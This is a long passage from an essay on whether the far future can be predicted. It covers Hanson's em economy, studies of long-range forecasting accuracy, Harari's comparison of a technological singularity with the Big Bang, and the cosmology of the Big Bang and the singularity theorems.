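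Hanson's argument about wages illustrates his method. Suppose an em, or emulated human brain, does work worth $10 an hour and the computer that runs it costs $1 an hour. Each new copy earns its owner $9 an hour, so people keep making copies, and the growing supply lowers the wage until it barely covers the cost of the computer. Firms also prefer copies of the best workers, so Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred people. They would crowd into a few dense cities, where messages arrive sooner, and work most of the time. He thinks the economy might double every month or so, and that the whole period might last only a year or two of calendar time before something else, about which he says far less, replaced it.

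Hanson's approach gives a much more detailed picture than physics or instrumental convergence can, because it keeps human minds and changes only how cheap they are to copy. It fails if that assumption is wrong. Today's AI systems were made by training on huge amounts of data, without scanning brains, so his starting point looks less likely now than it did in 2016. The argument about wages might still hold, since it needs only workers that are cheap to copy, but the predictions about psychology would have to be dropped.

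### How well people forecast over decades

Arguments that the distant future is predictable are easier to trust if some forecasters have predicted it successfully. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence of this and reported disappointing results in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He found that people who made forecasts ten or more years ahead rarely stated how confident they were, and often wrote too vaguely for anyone to check them. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would progress to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but nobody can say for certain what would count as such a machine. Other forecasts were precise, such as one from 1980 that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, which was about 3% too high.

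Muehlhauser also commissioned the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology to check at least 400 old long-term forecasts, but he found the results hard to learn from too. Many forecasters had given no probabilities, and it was difficult to tell whether they had done well at hard forecasts or had only made easy ones.

Technology forecasts have a mixed record. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. Forecasting may have been easier in that field because the steady fall in the price of computing let forecasters see roughly what machines would soon be able to do.

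The best test of 25-year forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts he had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast whether particular borders would change. Some were specialists in the subject and the rest were well-educated people from other fields.

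The score for each forecast is (f − x)², where f is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. As a benchmark, the researchers scored an imaginary forecaster who knew in advance how often such events would happen, but not where.

| Subject | Years ahead | Benchmark | Non-specialists | Specialists |
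| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average they had given a probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't. One wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan held tests the next year, and North Korea followed in 2006. On borders, specialists did no better than the other forecasters, and at 25 years both groups only slightly beat the benchmark.

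Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The samples were small, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly. The 25 years were also fairly calm. The specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the non-specialists did, so a single nuclear war before 2022 would have given them the worse scores on that question.

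The researchers extended the fitted curves to see how accuracy might fade. After a little more than 50 years, forecasts about borders would be no better than always saying 50%. Forecasts about nuclear weapons would still be better than that after a century. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no change" also beats saying 50% as long as fewer than a quarter of the cases change.

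Economic forecasts become less reliable on a similar timescale. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six simple statistical models on 136 series, such as inflation and growth in income per head, from up to 18 countries over roughly 150 years. They fitted each model to 48 years of data and used it to produce a range meant to have a 68% chance of containing the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated this. For each kind of series, at least one model's ranges were about right at 10 and 25 years, but no model was reliable at 50 years.

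Nobody has scored a large set of precise, century-long forecasts, so any conclusion about 2126 is an extrapolation. These studies suggest that forecasting skill can last for 25 years on slow-moving subjects but is mostly unproven after 50. They also cover a period in which humans made all the decisions. The nuclear specialists succeeded partly because they understood what governments wanted and what could stop them, and we might lack that knowledge about successors.

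The possibility of a drastic change is a reason to trust long forecasts less, but not to ignore them. If each year brings a 1% chance of a change so great that past patterns stop being any guide, the chance of at least one such change in a century is 63%, using the formula that Tetlock and colleagues give for cumulative risk, 1 − (1 − 0.01)^100. Someone who accepts that 1% should then give the old patterns a weight of about 37% when thinking about 2126. Giving them no weight would make sense only if such a change were certain by then.

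### What these constraints leave open

All of this could be right and still not help much with what people most want to know, which is whether there will be people, how they will live and what they will care about. These outcomes depend on the mind's aims, and the constraints would be the same for any aims. A mind that captured the Sun's light, as in the Landauer example, could leave us the Earth's share, which is less than one part in two billion, and lose almost nothing. Physics doesn't determine whether it would. Instrumental convergence is a reason to think it might want that share as well. But if Thorstad is right that agents weigh several goals against one another, even a slight concern for people could be enough for it to leave us that light.

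Bostrom accepted part of this in 1998. He wrote that even if we knew which value would dominate the future, it might be hard to work out what arrangement of matter would serve it best. We might also be unable to imagine what living in that future would feel like, even if we could predict, for example, that a superintelligence would fill the universe with pleasure. He thought that in this sense a superintelligence's world could be as incomprehensible to us as ours is to goldfish, though we could still usefully predict many aspects of how its inhabitants think and behave.

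With Hanson's ems, an economist might predict how many short-lived copies a firm would make of its best engineer on a busy morning. If one copy stops running at lunchtime while the original carries on, people may disagree about whether anybody has died, even if they agree on every fact about the firm.

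## Harari's comparison with the Big Bang

Harari expects a time when "me" and "you" will no longer be relevant to anyone's life. People who disagree about whether a deleted em (a brain emulation) has died still think the answer matters, but at that point it no longer would.

Harari compares the singularity with the Big Bang near the end of *Sapiens*, a history of humankind published in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014. He opens the book with the Big Bang and divides everything since then into physics, chemistry, biology and history. He adds that the Scientific Revolution "may well end history and start something completely different". The last chapter, "The End of Homo Sapiens", considers what that might be and returns to the Big Bang.

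### The passage in *Sapiens*

Natural selection shaped living things for almost four billion years. Harari thinks engineers may replace it by altering genes, joining bodies to machines or creating beings with no organic parts. For example, most kinds of vole, a small rodent, are promiscuous, but geneticists claimed to have found the genes that make one species faithful, and Harari asks why engineers could not do the same for people. He also imagines computers linking several brains, so that one cyborg, a being with organic and mechanical parts, could remember another's experiences as if they were its own.

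The part headed "The Singularity" begins with more ordinary questions, such as whether insurers may ask for our DNA scans and whether the rich will buy superhuman abilities. Harari then complains that most science fiction gives better spaceships and guns to people just like us, when technology's real potential is to change the people. He describes a cyborg that is eternally young, has no sexuality, can share thoughts directly with others, and concentrates and remembers a thousand times better than we do. It is never angry or sad, but has emotions and desires that "we cannot begin to ...".

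Harari writes that an accurate description of such a future is "by definition incomprehensible", and that a film about the cyborg's life would be like *Hamlet* performed for Neanderthals. He describes the Big Bang as a singularity at which neither the known laws of nature nor time existed, so it is meaningless to say that anything existed before it. He says we may be fast approaching a new singularity, at which "me, you, men, women, love and hate" will become irrelevant, and that anything happening beyond that point "is meaningless to us".

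The two comparisons support different conclusions. *Hamlet* has a meaning even if a Neanderthal audience would miss it, which suggests that our successors' lives would make sense to them but not to us. Only the Big Bang comparison suggests that our questions about their lives would have no answer, because, as Harari describes it, there is nothing before the Big Bang to understand. Harari moves from the first comparison to the second without an argument.

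The *Hamlet* comparison is also weaker than it looks. In his first chapter, Harari writes that early humans loved, formed close friendships and competed for status and power. If so, Neanderthals might understand some of *Hamlet* in translation, since it is about a murdered father and a stolen throne.

### The argument in steps

Harari relies on examples and comparisons, and leaves some of his premises unstated. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

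1. Engineers will become able to change people's bodies, emotions and desires as well as their tools.
2. People will use this ability, and their successors will have no sexes, no fully separate minds and no emotions like ours.
3. The concepts of me, you, men, women, love and hate matter only in a world of beings with sexes, separate minds and emotions like ours.
4. So these concepts will be irrelevant in the successors' world.
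5. Events have meaning for us only through these concepts.
6. So events in the successors' world are meaningless to us.

Harari spends most of the chapter on the first two premises. He argues that nobody can stop the research, because it is part of what he calls the Gilgamesh Project, the quest to defeat death. If a cure for Alzheimer's disease also gave healthy people much better memories, he doubts that any police force could keep it from them. This is a good reason to expect better memories, but a weaker reason to expect people without sexes or anger, because fewer people would want those changes.

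Harari never states premises 3 and 5, and relies on the comparison with the Big Bang instead. If time began with the Big Bang, the word "before" cannot apply to it, because "before" refers to an order in time. For the comparison to work, he would have to show that "love" depends on human biology as strictly as "before" depends on time.

Premise 5 seems too strong. As far as anyone knows, worker bees neither love nor hate one another, yet beekeepers understand much of what happens in a hive and care whether it survives. A weaker premise would be that without love, hate and separate people, we could not care about events as we care about human lives. That would support only the conclusion that the successors' history might not move us, not that it would be meaningless.

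Calling the future incomprehensible "by definition" does not help either. If Harari defines the cyborg as a being beyond our understanding, the definition gives us no reason to expect anyone to build one.

### Changed desires and greater intelligence

Of the cyborg's traits, only memory and concentration have much to do with intelligence, and Harari's argument doesn't need them. A woman with a thousand times our memory could still marry, quarrel with her husband and grieve when he died, and all six of Harari's concepts would apply to her. The concepts might not apply to people of average intelligence who had no sexuality, shared their memories and never felt anger or affection.

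Vinge, unlike Harari, made superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. A world run by superhumanly intelligent machines that loved and hated exactly as we do would therefore qualify only under Vinge's definition, while a world of sexless people with merged minds and ordinary intelligence would qualify only under Harari's. Vinge comes closest to Harari when he remarks that ideas of good and evil rest on the assumption that minds are isolated.

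Vinge and Harari also have different complaints about science fiction. Vinge thought that careful writers could no longer see past the arrival of smarter minds. Harari thinks that writers rarely describe people whose feelings differ from ours because no audience could follow the story.

None of the chapter's twenty notes cites Vinge or Kurzweil. The only note in the part about the singularity concerns the falling cost of reading DNA. By 2011 futurists had used the word for decades, so Harari may well have picked it up from them, but his explanation comes from cosmology.

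### What Harari takes back

Harari weakens the claim within a few pages. He writes that it would be surprising if his forecasts came true in full, and notes that people once expected colonies on Mars by 2000 while nobody foresaw the internet. He calls his scenes of the future "just stimulants for your imagination". He still wants readers to take seriously the possibility that consciousness and identity could change so much that the word "human" comes into question. He gives no date, but mentions guesses ranging from this century to the next millennium.

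Those caveats are about whether the change will happen, but other remarks conflict with the claim that we could make no sense of it. Harari doubts that the successors would be interested in Christianity or Islam, that their societies could be communist or capitalist, or that their genders could be male or female. These are negative forecasts, but they still describe the successors in our own vocabulary. He also says that scientists could create something "truly superior to us" that would look at us as condescendingly as we look at Neanderthals. But if events in the successors' world are meaningless to us, we cannot call its inhabitants superior or condescending.

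Harari's comparison conflicts most sharply with his claims about the people who design humanity's successors. He holds that the designers' culture would shape at least the first generation, and that the choice between capitalism, Islam and feminism might send the successors "careening in entirely different directions". He therefore thinks the great debates of history still matter. He says we cannot stop the scientists but can try to influence the direction they take.

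We could affect a future that is meaningless to us, just as someone choosing between two sealed boxes decides which one gets opened but has no reason to prefer either. Harari, however, wants us to think hard about the choice, which is worthwhile only if successors designed by feminists would differ from successors designed by capitalists in ways that we can recognise and care about. Bostrom's case against an entirely unpredictable singularity rested on a similar point.

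The two claims would be compatible if our influence faded. People would design the first generation and could understand it. That generation would design the next according to its own ideas, and after many generations our concepts might not apply to anything in the successors' lives. Harari's phrase "at least the first generation" fits this reading. But then our concepts would lose their relevance gradually, with no single point at which they all failed. We would also best understand the early stages, where our choices matter most.

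### "What do we want to want?"

At the end of the chapter, Harari asks what we want to become, which he treats as the usual question about human enhancement. People would answer it by comparing possible futures and choosing the one they like best. But engineers may soon be able to change what people like, so he replaces the question with "What do we want to want?"

The vole genes show why this is harder. Suppose parents could engineer a child never to want to leave a partner. A child with the change will probably grow up to be glad of it, while a child without it may grow up to value the freedom to leave. Either way, the adult judges the decision with desires that the parents chose or left alone, so the adult's approval cannot show that the parents decided well.

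The parents have to decide which desires are worth having, with only their present desires to guide them. People already face a mild version of this problem. A smoker who wishes she did not crave cigarettes has what philosophers call a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires. She can try to change the craving, but her decision to do so still depends on her other desires.

Harari's closing question about new desires makes sense only if we can say something about the people who will have them. Asking whether our descendants should still want to love one another, for example, assumes that we can apply the concept of love to them, even if only to say that they lack it. His question is therefore a reason to doubt his claim that everything beyond the singularity is meaningless to us.

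### How readers took the passage

In *An Evolutionary Singularity*, published in ACM Ubiquity, the computer scientist Peter Denning welcomes the passage as an alternative to the usual story about machines. He points out that forecasts of a technological singularity assume machine intelligence, whereas in Harari's account our species goes extinct by human choice. He adds that even if the new beings were kind to us, *Homo sapiens* would die out because humans would want to join them.

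Denning sees that Harari's singularity does not depend on intelligent machines, but he makes the forecast sound firmer than it is. He says Harari expects the extinction in the next hundred years or so, and he leaves out the warning that the forecasts are unlikely to come true in full. The word "choice" also needs qualifying, because in Harari's account people choose one medical treatment after another without anyone deciding to end the species.

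Chris Knight (2014), reviewing *Sapiens* for *Times Higher Education*, called it a mixture of "fascinating facts, plausible theories and bizarre speculations". He found too much salesmanship in the book but thought its warnings deserved attention. His summary of the ending is unreliable, though. He writes that Harari's best hope for us is to upload our brains to hard drives, when Harari only asks whether such a copy would be you or someone else.

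*Seeing the Future through the Deep Past*, a post on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, calls the possible futures the "one major disappointment" of Harari's book, though it grants that he presents them as guesses. A magazine profile reposted by CFHU, a Canadian charity supporting the Hebrew University, quotes the sentence about the singularity and remarks that the book ends "perhaps conveniently" with a cliffhanger.

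### What Harari has said since

In his next book, *Homo Deus*, Harari compares our upgraded descendants with Greek gods, in a passage quoted by Eliason, a writer who posted extracts from the book. They would keep their foibles but could "love, hate, create and destroy on a much grander scale than us", so love and hate would matter more than ever instead of becoming irrelevant. Harari also describes the change as gradual, with people altering one feature and then another. In a talk about the book, Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he said that *Homo sapiens* would probably disappear within a century or two by upgrading itself, rather than at the hands of robots.

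Harari has since moved closer to Vinge. In *How to safeguard your mind in the age of junk information*, a video on the themes of his book *Nexus* (2024), he calls AI "alien intelligence" because we cannot predict the stories, ideas and strategies it will come up with. In 2025 he based his concern directly on intelligence, saying in the Wall Street Journal's *'Sapiens' Author Yuval Noah Harari on the Promise and Peril of AI* that no other species has rivalled our intelligence for tens of thousands of years, and that we now have "real competition on the planet".

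Harari's main example in 2026 was a cow. A cow can see people but knows nothing of the bond market, even though a change in bond prices may bankrupt its owner and send it to slaughter. On a podcast reported by Plant Based News' *Artificial Intelligence*, he said that AI systems need not be evil to create "a world which we cannot understand", and that in ten years we could be the cows. He repeated the comparison in a conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, released on 18 November. According to the Romanian report *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni*, he feared that AI would develop systems of finance, government and research that humanity as a whole could not understand.

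The comparison with the cow makes a different claim from *Sapiens*, where people changed until our concepts no longer fitted them. Here people stay as they are and the institutions around them become too complicated to follow. Some people understand the bond market and cows don't, so the example is about understanding and doesn't suggest that any concept has stopped applying. Hanson's objection to Vinge's comparison with a dog applies here too, since people, unlike cows, can ask how a system works and demand a simpler one.

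Harari's recent remarks also suggest that love and the self will remain important concepts. In an interview with *The Economist*, summarised in Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*, he warned that AI makes it possible to mass-produce intimacy. He said that a system can claim to be in love or sad without feeling anything, which would worry people only if they still cared whether love is real.

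On the first day of 2026, Harari wrote that AI would create even the words in our thoughts, and asked, "When my words belong to someone else, who am I?" Antena 3's *Mesajul terifiant postat de Yuval Harari în prima zi a anului* (2026) reports that he urged people to identify less with words. His earlier book *Sapiens* explains a similar Buddhist teaching, that people are not their feelings. If that teaching is right, new emotions alone would not make "me" irrelevant.

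In October 2026, Harari told a conference in Taiwan that AI would probably be smarter than people within ten years and that whole societies could lose the ability to understand the world. But he added that such forecasts are only possibilities and that there is still time to choose, according to World Journal's *遠見高峰會／學者哈拉瑞：AI競賽已近瘋狂 無人放慢腳步* (2026).

In an interview the same month, reported in Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*, he described the loss of understanding as "collective dementia" and agreed with Elon Musk that money might disappear within a decade. The interviewer asked how people would then buy bread. "Nobody knows," Harari said. "We have no idea." Both he and the interviewer assumed that people would still want bread.

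## What physics says about the Big Bang, and whether the comparison holds

Harari's comparison rests on three claims about physics: the known laws of nature did not exist at the Big Bang, time did not exist either, and it is therefore meaningless to say that anything existed before the Big Bang. Cosmologists know enough about the early universe to test all three.

### Running the expansion backwards

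Galaxies are moving apart, so the universe used to be denser. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the density determines how fast space expands. If space is flat on large scales, the equation is

H² = (8πG/3) × ρ

where ρ is the density, G is the gravitational constant, and H is the rate at which distances grow, as a fraction of the distance.

In the early universe, most of the energy was radiation. When all distances double, the same radiation fills eight times the volume. Each wave also stretches to twice its length, which halves its energy, so the density falls by a factor of 16. Distances in such a universe grow in proportion to the square root of its age t, and its density is

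ρ = 3 / (32πG × t²)

Halving the universe's age makes the density four times higher. Ordinary matter gives the same 1/t² pattern with a different constant. At t = 0 the formula has no value because it would require dividing by zero.

The table shows what the formula gives for a cubic centimetre of the universe, counting energy as mass. The events come from the timeline in Keus (2026), *Particle Cosmology*.

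| Age | Mass in a cubic centimetre | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^−12 seconds | about 75 Earths | the electromagnetic and weak forces separate |
| 10^−6 seconds | 450 billion tonnes | quarks join into protons and neutrons |
| 1 second | 450 kilograms | neutrinos stop interacting with other particles |
| 3 minutes | 14 grams | protons and neutrons join into light nuclei |

The formula gives a density for every age above zero, so the model has no first moment. In *Time in Cosmology*, the philosopher Chris Smeenk compares this to an interval of numbers that leaves out its endpoint. There is no smallest number above 0, because half of any such number is smaller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests labelling moments by the logarithm of the age. One second then gets the label 0, a millionth of a second gets −6, and the Big Bang would get minus infinity. This makes it easier to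 see that "time zero" is not an event.

### From one second back to the Planck time

By one second after the Big Bang, the universe had cooled below ten billion degrees, according to *Accurate neural network emulator for primordial light element abundances* (2025). It held mostly light, neutrinos, electrons and positrons, with a few protons and neutrons. A typical particle had an energy of about a million electronvolts. Colliders reach energies more than a million times higher, so physicists have directly tested how matter behaves under such conditions.

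Physicists can also check the results of what happened next. When nuclei began to form, there was about one neutron for every seven protons. In every sixteen particles, two neutrons joined two protons to make a helium nucleus, leaving twelve protons as hydrogen. Helium should therefore make up 4/16, or a quarter, of the mass, which is close to what astronomers measure in gas that stars have barely altered.

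Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gives a more precise check. All of it formed in the first few minutes, and stars only destroy it. *Precision Cosmology with the Lightest Elements* (Pettini and Cooke, 2025) describes how astronomers look for it in distant gas clouds where few stars have formed. When light from a bright object behind a cloud passes through it, deuterium absorbs the light at slightly shorter wavelengths than ordinary hydrogen does. In their own analyses, Pettini and Cooke hid the results from themselves until they had chosen the best method. The eight best measurements give about one deuterium atom for every 40,000 hydrogen atoms.

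From that ratio and the nuclear physics of the first minutes, cosmologists calculate how much ordinary matter the universe contains. They can also calculate it from the microwave background, the light that has travelled freely since atoms formed about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. The two answers agree within 1%. But ordinary matter makes up less than 5% of the universe's energy, and nobody knows what the rest is.

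Physicists are much less sure about the first tiny fraction of a second. Many think that space expanded enormously in that time, a process called inflation, but this remains contested. They stop trusting general relativity at around the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, which is the only time that can be formed by multiplying and dividing powers of the gravitational constant, the speed of light and the constant of quantum theory. Crowther (2025) explains in *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* that general relativity is normally enough for very large things and quantum theory for very small ones. At densities of up to 10^93 grams per cubic centimetre, physicists expect to need both, but they have no accepted theory that combines them. The 1/t² formula reaches densities of this order near the Planck time, so its failure at t = 0 is outside the range where anyone has reason to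 rely on it.

### What the singularity theorems prove

Einstein and others suspected that the Big Bang singularity came from assuming a perfectly smooth universe. If you film marbles flying out from exactly one point and play the film backwards, they all collide, but most would miss one another if they had started from slightly different positions. In the 1960s Roger Penrose, Stephen Hawking and Robert Geroch proved that irregularities alone do not remove the singularity.

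Hawking's theorem about the universe assumes that gravity always attracts, that the state of the universe at one time fixes its state at all others, and that space is expanding everywhere at no less than some minimum rate. Papadopoulos (2026), in *Notes on the singularity theorems of general relativity*, gives the proof, which in outline goes like this:

1. Trace the paths of freely falling objects back in time. Neighbouring paths draw together, and gravity makes them do so faster and faster.
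2. After a limited time, neighbouring paths cross.
3. A path that continues beyond such a crossing is never the longest route, by the traveller's own clock, between the present and the event it reaches.
4. Under the assumptions, a longest route exists from the present to every earlier event.
5. So no event lies further back than the limit on crossing times, and paths that should continue beyond it must end.

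The time limit comes from the same mathematics as finite-time blow-up. If x is the rate at which neighbouring paths converge, then x grows at a rate of at least x², so it becomes infinite within a time of 1/x. For today's rate of expansion, that is about 14 billion years. Dark energy, which is now speeding up the expansion, breaks the assumption that gravity always attracts. But Arvind Borde, Alan Guth and Alexander Vilenkin proved in 2003 that paths still end in the past if the universe has been expanding on average.

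The theorems prove geodesic incompleteness, meaning that at least one such path ends, but they do not prove that density becomes infinite there. Landsman (2022) points out that Penrose's 1965 theorem, which concerns collapsing stars, does not even prove that a black hole forms.

Physicists disagree about how to interpret the paths that end. Papadopoulos calls the results "existence theorems", but grants that they give few clues about what a singularity is like. Romero (2026) disagrees with this reading in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, arguing that the theorems apply to models of spacetime and show that a model is incomplete under certain conditions, much as a map may have an edge although the land continues. On this view, singularities do not exist as objects. Romero criticises writers who treat them as objects, such as the philosopher Quentin Smith, who expected a "chaotic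 outpouring" from a singularity.

Romero concludes that physicists should look for a theory whose models do not stop. Smeenk, following the philosopher John Earman, is less sure that general relativity has failed, because its equations hold at every moment the model contains, and the model does not contain t = 0. Romero and Smeenk disagree about whether a path that stops is a defect in the theory or may be a feature of the world. One common argument for calling it a defect is that nothing seems to explain why spacetime would stop at one place and not another. That is a reasonable suspicion but hardly a proof, since some features of the universe may have no explanation.

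### Whether observation could show a beginning

Even a perfect theory might not settle whether the universe began. Linford (2026), in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, starts from the fact that observers receive signals only from their own past, not from the whole universe. He holds that the universe had a beginning only if every path into the past is finite and all observers agree on which direction the past is.

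Linford builds on work by David Malament and J. B. Manchak, who showed that almost any model universe has a counterpart with a different overall shape in which every observer would see exactly the same things. Their method takes infinitely many copies of the original universe, cuts slits in them and joins them in a row. Each copy contains everything that one observer could ever have seen, and the regions between the copies can have any shape. Linford puts a region there in which some paths extend forever into the past. He also joins on a cloud of dust expanding from a white hole, which is a black hole reversed in time, to answer the objection that such a universe would break the laws of physics. The result obeys Einstein's equations and contains no negative energy.

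These twins look very artificial, and Linford agrees that any one of them is improbable. But there are a great many, and he sees no good argument that they are improbable when taken together. Experience does not rule them out either, because the known laws mostly describe what happens in small regions, and the twins obey the same laws. He concludes that we should be agnostic about whether the universe had a beginning.

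His argument shows that observations cannot exclude a universe without a beginning, but it gives no reason to believe in one. It also doesn't weaken the evidence from deuterium, since every twin includes the same hot, dense early period in our own past.

### Harari's three statements

In his claim about the laws of nature, Harari confuses the laws with our knowledge of them. The known laws work well back to the first second and probably much earlier. Physicists don't know which laws applied close to the Planck time, but that isn't evidence that there were no laws then.

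His claim that time did not exist at the Big Bang is true only in the sense that t = 0 is not a moment. Every moment in general relativity's model has an earlier one, so the model does not describe a timeless state from which time emerged.

Smeenk discusses an idea closer to Harari's claim. Very early on, before particles had mass, the laws of physics may have been the same at every scale. If so, the concept of duration would have been of no use then, because nothing could have served as a clock and there would be no physical basis for saying that a process took one second rather than 1.3 hours. Events could still be ordered as earlier or later, because light could still travel from some to others.

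The claim that "before the Big Bang" is meaningless is correct within general relativity, because every moment in the model comes after t = 0. No one can extend the model past t = 0 while keeping Einstein's equations well defined. Smeenk therefore says that claims about an earlier period have to rest on some other theory.

In several theories, the universe existed before the Big Bang. Martin Bojowald, who applies a theory called loop quantum gravity to the universe, has argued that space shrinks to a minimum size and then expands again. In the cyclic model of Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok, which draws on string theory, the Big Bang is a passage from an earlier phase. According to *Few-grid-point simulations of Big Bang singularity in quantum cosmology* (2025), most researchers who apply quantum theory to the Big Bang expect a bounce, though two recently concluded the opposite. No observation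 has yet confirmed any of these models.

A bounce would make "before the Big Bang" meaningful, though perhaps not in the usual sense. We tell past from future partly because disorder increases over time. *Time as a Cosmological Phenomenon* (2025) argues that if the universe was very orderly at the bounce, disorder would increase in both directions away from it. People on either side would then remember the bounce as part of their past, and neither side would be the earlier one.

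Romero thinks general relativity cannot explain what set off the expansion, but that the question is still meaningful. This distinction matters most for Harari, because a better theory might answer a question that is only out of reach for now, but not one that is meaningless.

Harari's picture is also less standard than he implies. In a survey run with the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine*, 68.4% of 1,675 respondents took "the Big Bang" to mean a hot, dense state from which the universe evolved, and 20% took it to imply a singularity and a beginning of time. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) cautions that anyone could take part, so the figures may not represent all physicists. The question was about what the phrase means, so the answers cannot show whether time had a beginning. But most respondents evidently share the view of Guth, who called the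 theory one of "the aftermath of the bang" (*Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics*, 2025).

### Before the Big Bang and after the singularity

Even if all three statements were true, the comparison would reverse the direction of time. The Big Bang limits what anyone can say about earlier times, while a technological singularity is supposed to limit what we can say about later ones. We live after the Big Bang and know a great deal about what followed it because we can measure the deuterium and old light it left. After a technological singularity, only the successors would be in that position, and they could study us from our records much as astronomers study the universe's first minutes.

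A closer match would be a Big Crunch, in which the universe collapses and time ends. But nothing comes after a Big Crunch, whereas Harari writes about things happening beyond his singularity. If events take place there, history continues, and only our ability to describe it is in question. At most, the physics could support the claim that our present ideas stop working at some point, as general relativity does near the Planck time. It would not follow that the successors' world makes no sense, or that we could never find better ideas for describing it.

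The early universe offers a good example of a concept that does not apply, though it comes from well after t = 0. One second after the Big Bang, there were no atoms, but the question of how many atoms the universe then contained still has an answer, which is zero. The beings that Harari imagines succeeding humans might lack love in the same way. The question of how much love their world contains would then also have an intelligible answer, which is none. The comparison with a singularity works only if that question has no answer at all.

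### Hut's objection to technological singularities

The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) argues in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* that predictions of a technological singularity are as wrong as predictions of singularities in nature, because new laws take over before anything becomes infinite. Physicists use "singularity" as shorthand for something they do not yet understand, which Hut says misleads everyone else. He adds that nobody can extend an exponential trend beyond the range where it holds.

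Hut is right about finite-time blow-up, since no real quantity is likely to become infinite. But he combines this objection with a separate warning about extending trends. Only the warning applies to Kurzweil's exponential forecast, which contains no infinity for new laws to remove. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and Vinge's doubts about predicting smarter minds do not depend on an infinity either.

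Hut's main example, the early model of the atom, also helps Harari's case. The model had electrons circling the nucleus like planets. Quantum theory removed the model's infinity, but it also removed the familiar concept of an orbit. In quantum theory an electron has no exact position and speed at the same time, so the question of where it is on its orbit no longer has an answer. History could likewise pass a turning point where nothing becomes infinite but some of our concepts still fail.

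The same example also counts against Harari. When the idea of an orbit failed, physicists worked out new concepts instead of concluding that the inside of the atom was meaningless. They can now calculate, to many decimal places, the colours of light that hydrogen gives off.

### Whether an event horizon is a better image

Kurzweil once preferred a black hole's event horizon as the analogy for the technological singularity. The table compares the event horizon and the Big Bang with what Harari describes.

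| | Big Bang singularity in general relativity | Event horizon | Harari's singularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does anything happen on the far side? | there is no far side | yes | yes, the successors live there |
| Can anyone cross it? | no | yes, in one direction | yes, our descendants |
| Do our concepts apply there? | there is nothing to apply them to | yes | no |

An event horizon is a better analogy, except on the question of concepts, which matters most to Harari. It fits Vinge's claim that the future is unpredictable, though imperfectly. No signal from tomorrow reaches us today, with or without superintelligence, so in that sense every future lies behind a horizon, yet people still forecast it by reasoning from what they know. Vinge claims that our models fail, whereas general relativity still works behind an event horizon.

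Another property of black holes fits history rather well. No local measurement can detect an event horizon, and its position now depends on what will fall into the black hole later. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that we were already past the event horizon. If the analogy is accurate, he could not have known this, because whether we had crossed a point of no return by then depends partly on what people and machines do afterwards.

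Physicists have mistaken a horizon for a singularity before. Early in the history of relativity, Einstein and the astronomer Willem de Sitter argued about whether de Sitter's model of the universe contained a singularity. Smeenk recounts that both had looked at only part of the model. When others worked out the rest, the equations continued smoothly through the supposed singularity, which was an event horizon. In general relativity, the equations cannot be continued through the Big Bang in this way, because the density grows without limit. By analogy, one way to test Harari's claim is to apply a concept such as "love" to the beings he describes and see whether it still works.

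## How a concept can become irrelevant

A concept can stop working in at least four senses, and whether "love" would still work in the world Harari describes depends partly on which sense we mean.

A concept can become irrelevant because nothing falls under it. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning objects released a substance they called phlogiston. No such substance exists, but as *Conceptual Corruption* (2022) points out, we could not say "There is no such thing as phlogiston" if we had lost the concept.

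A concept can become irrelevant because people no longer have a use for it. A day's ride on horseback still covers the same distance, but drivers don't plan their journeys by it.

A concept can become irrelevant because people no longer care about it. The sociologist Peter Berger, quoted in Tabletalk's *Honor Lost Altogether* (2019), thought that modern secular cultures see honour and chastity as "ideological leftovers" at best. According to The New York Sun's *The Meaning of Honor*, the writer James Bowman describes the "virtual disappearance" of the word "honour" from everyday vocabulary. People can still understand a concept without caring about it, as when readers who would never fight a duel follow a novel about one.

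A concept may also become irrelevant because nobody can understand it. For more than a thousand years nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs, so no one could learn from the inscriptions what the Egyptians meant by *maat*, their word for truth, justice and the right order of the world. Scholars recovered the concept after they deciphered the script in the 1820s.

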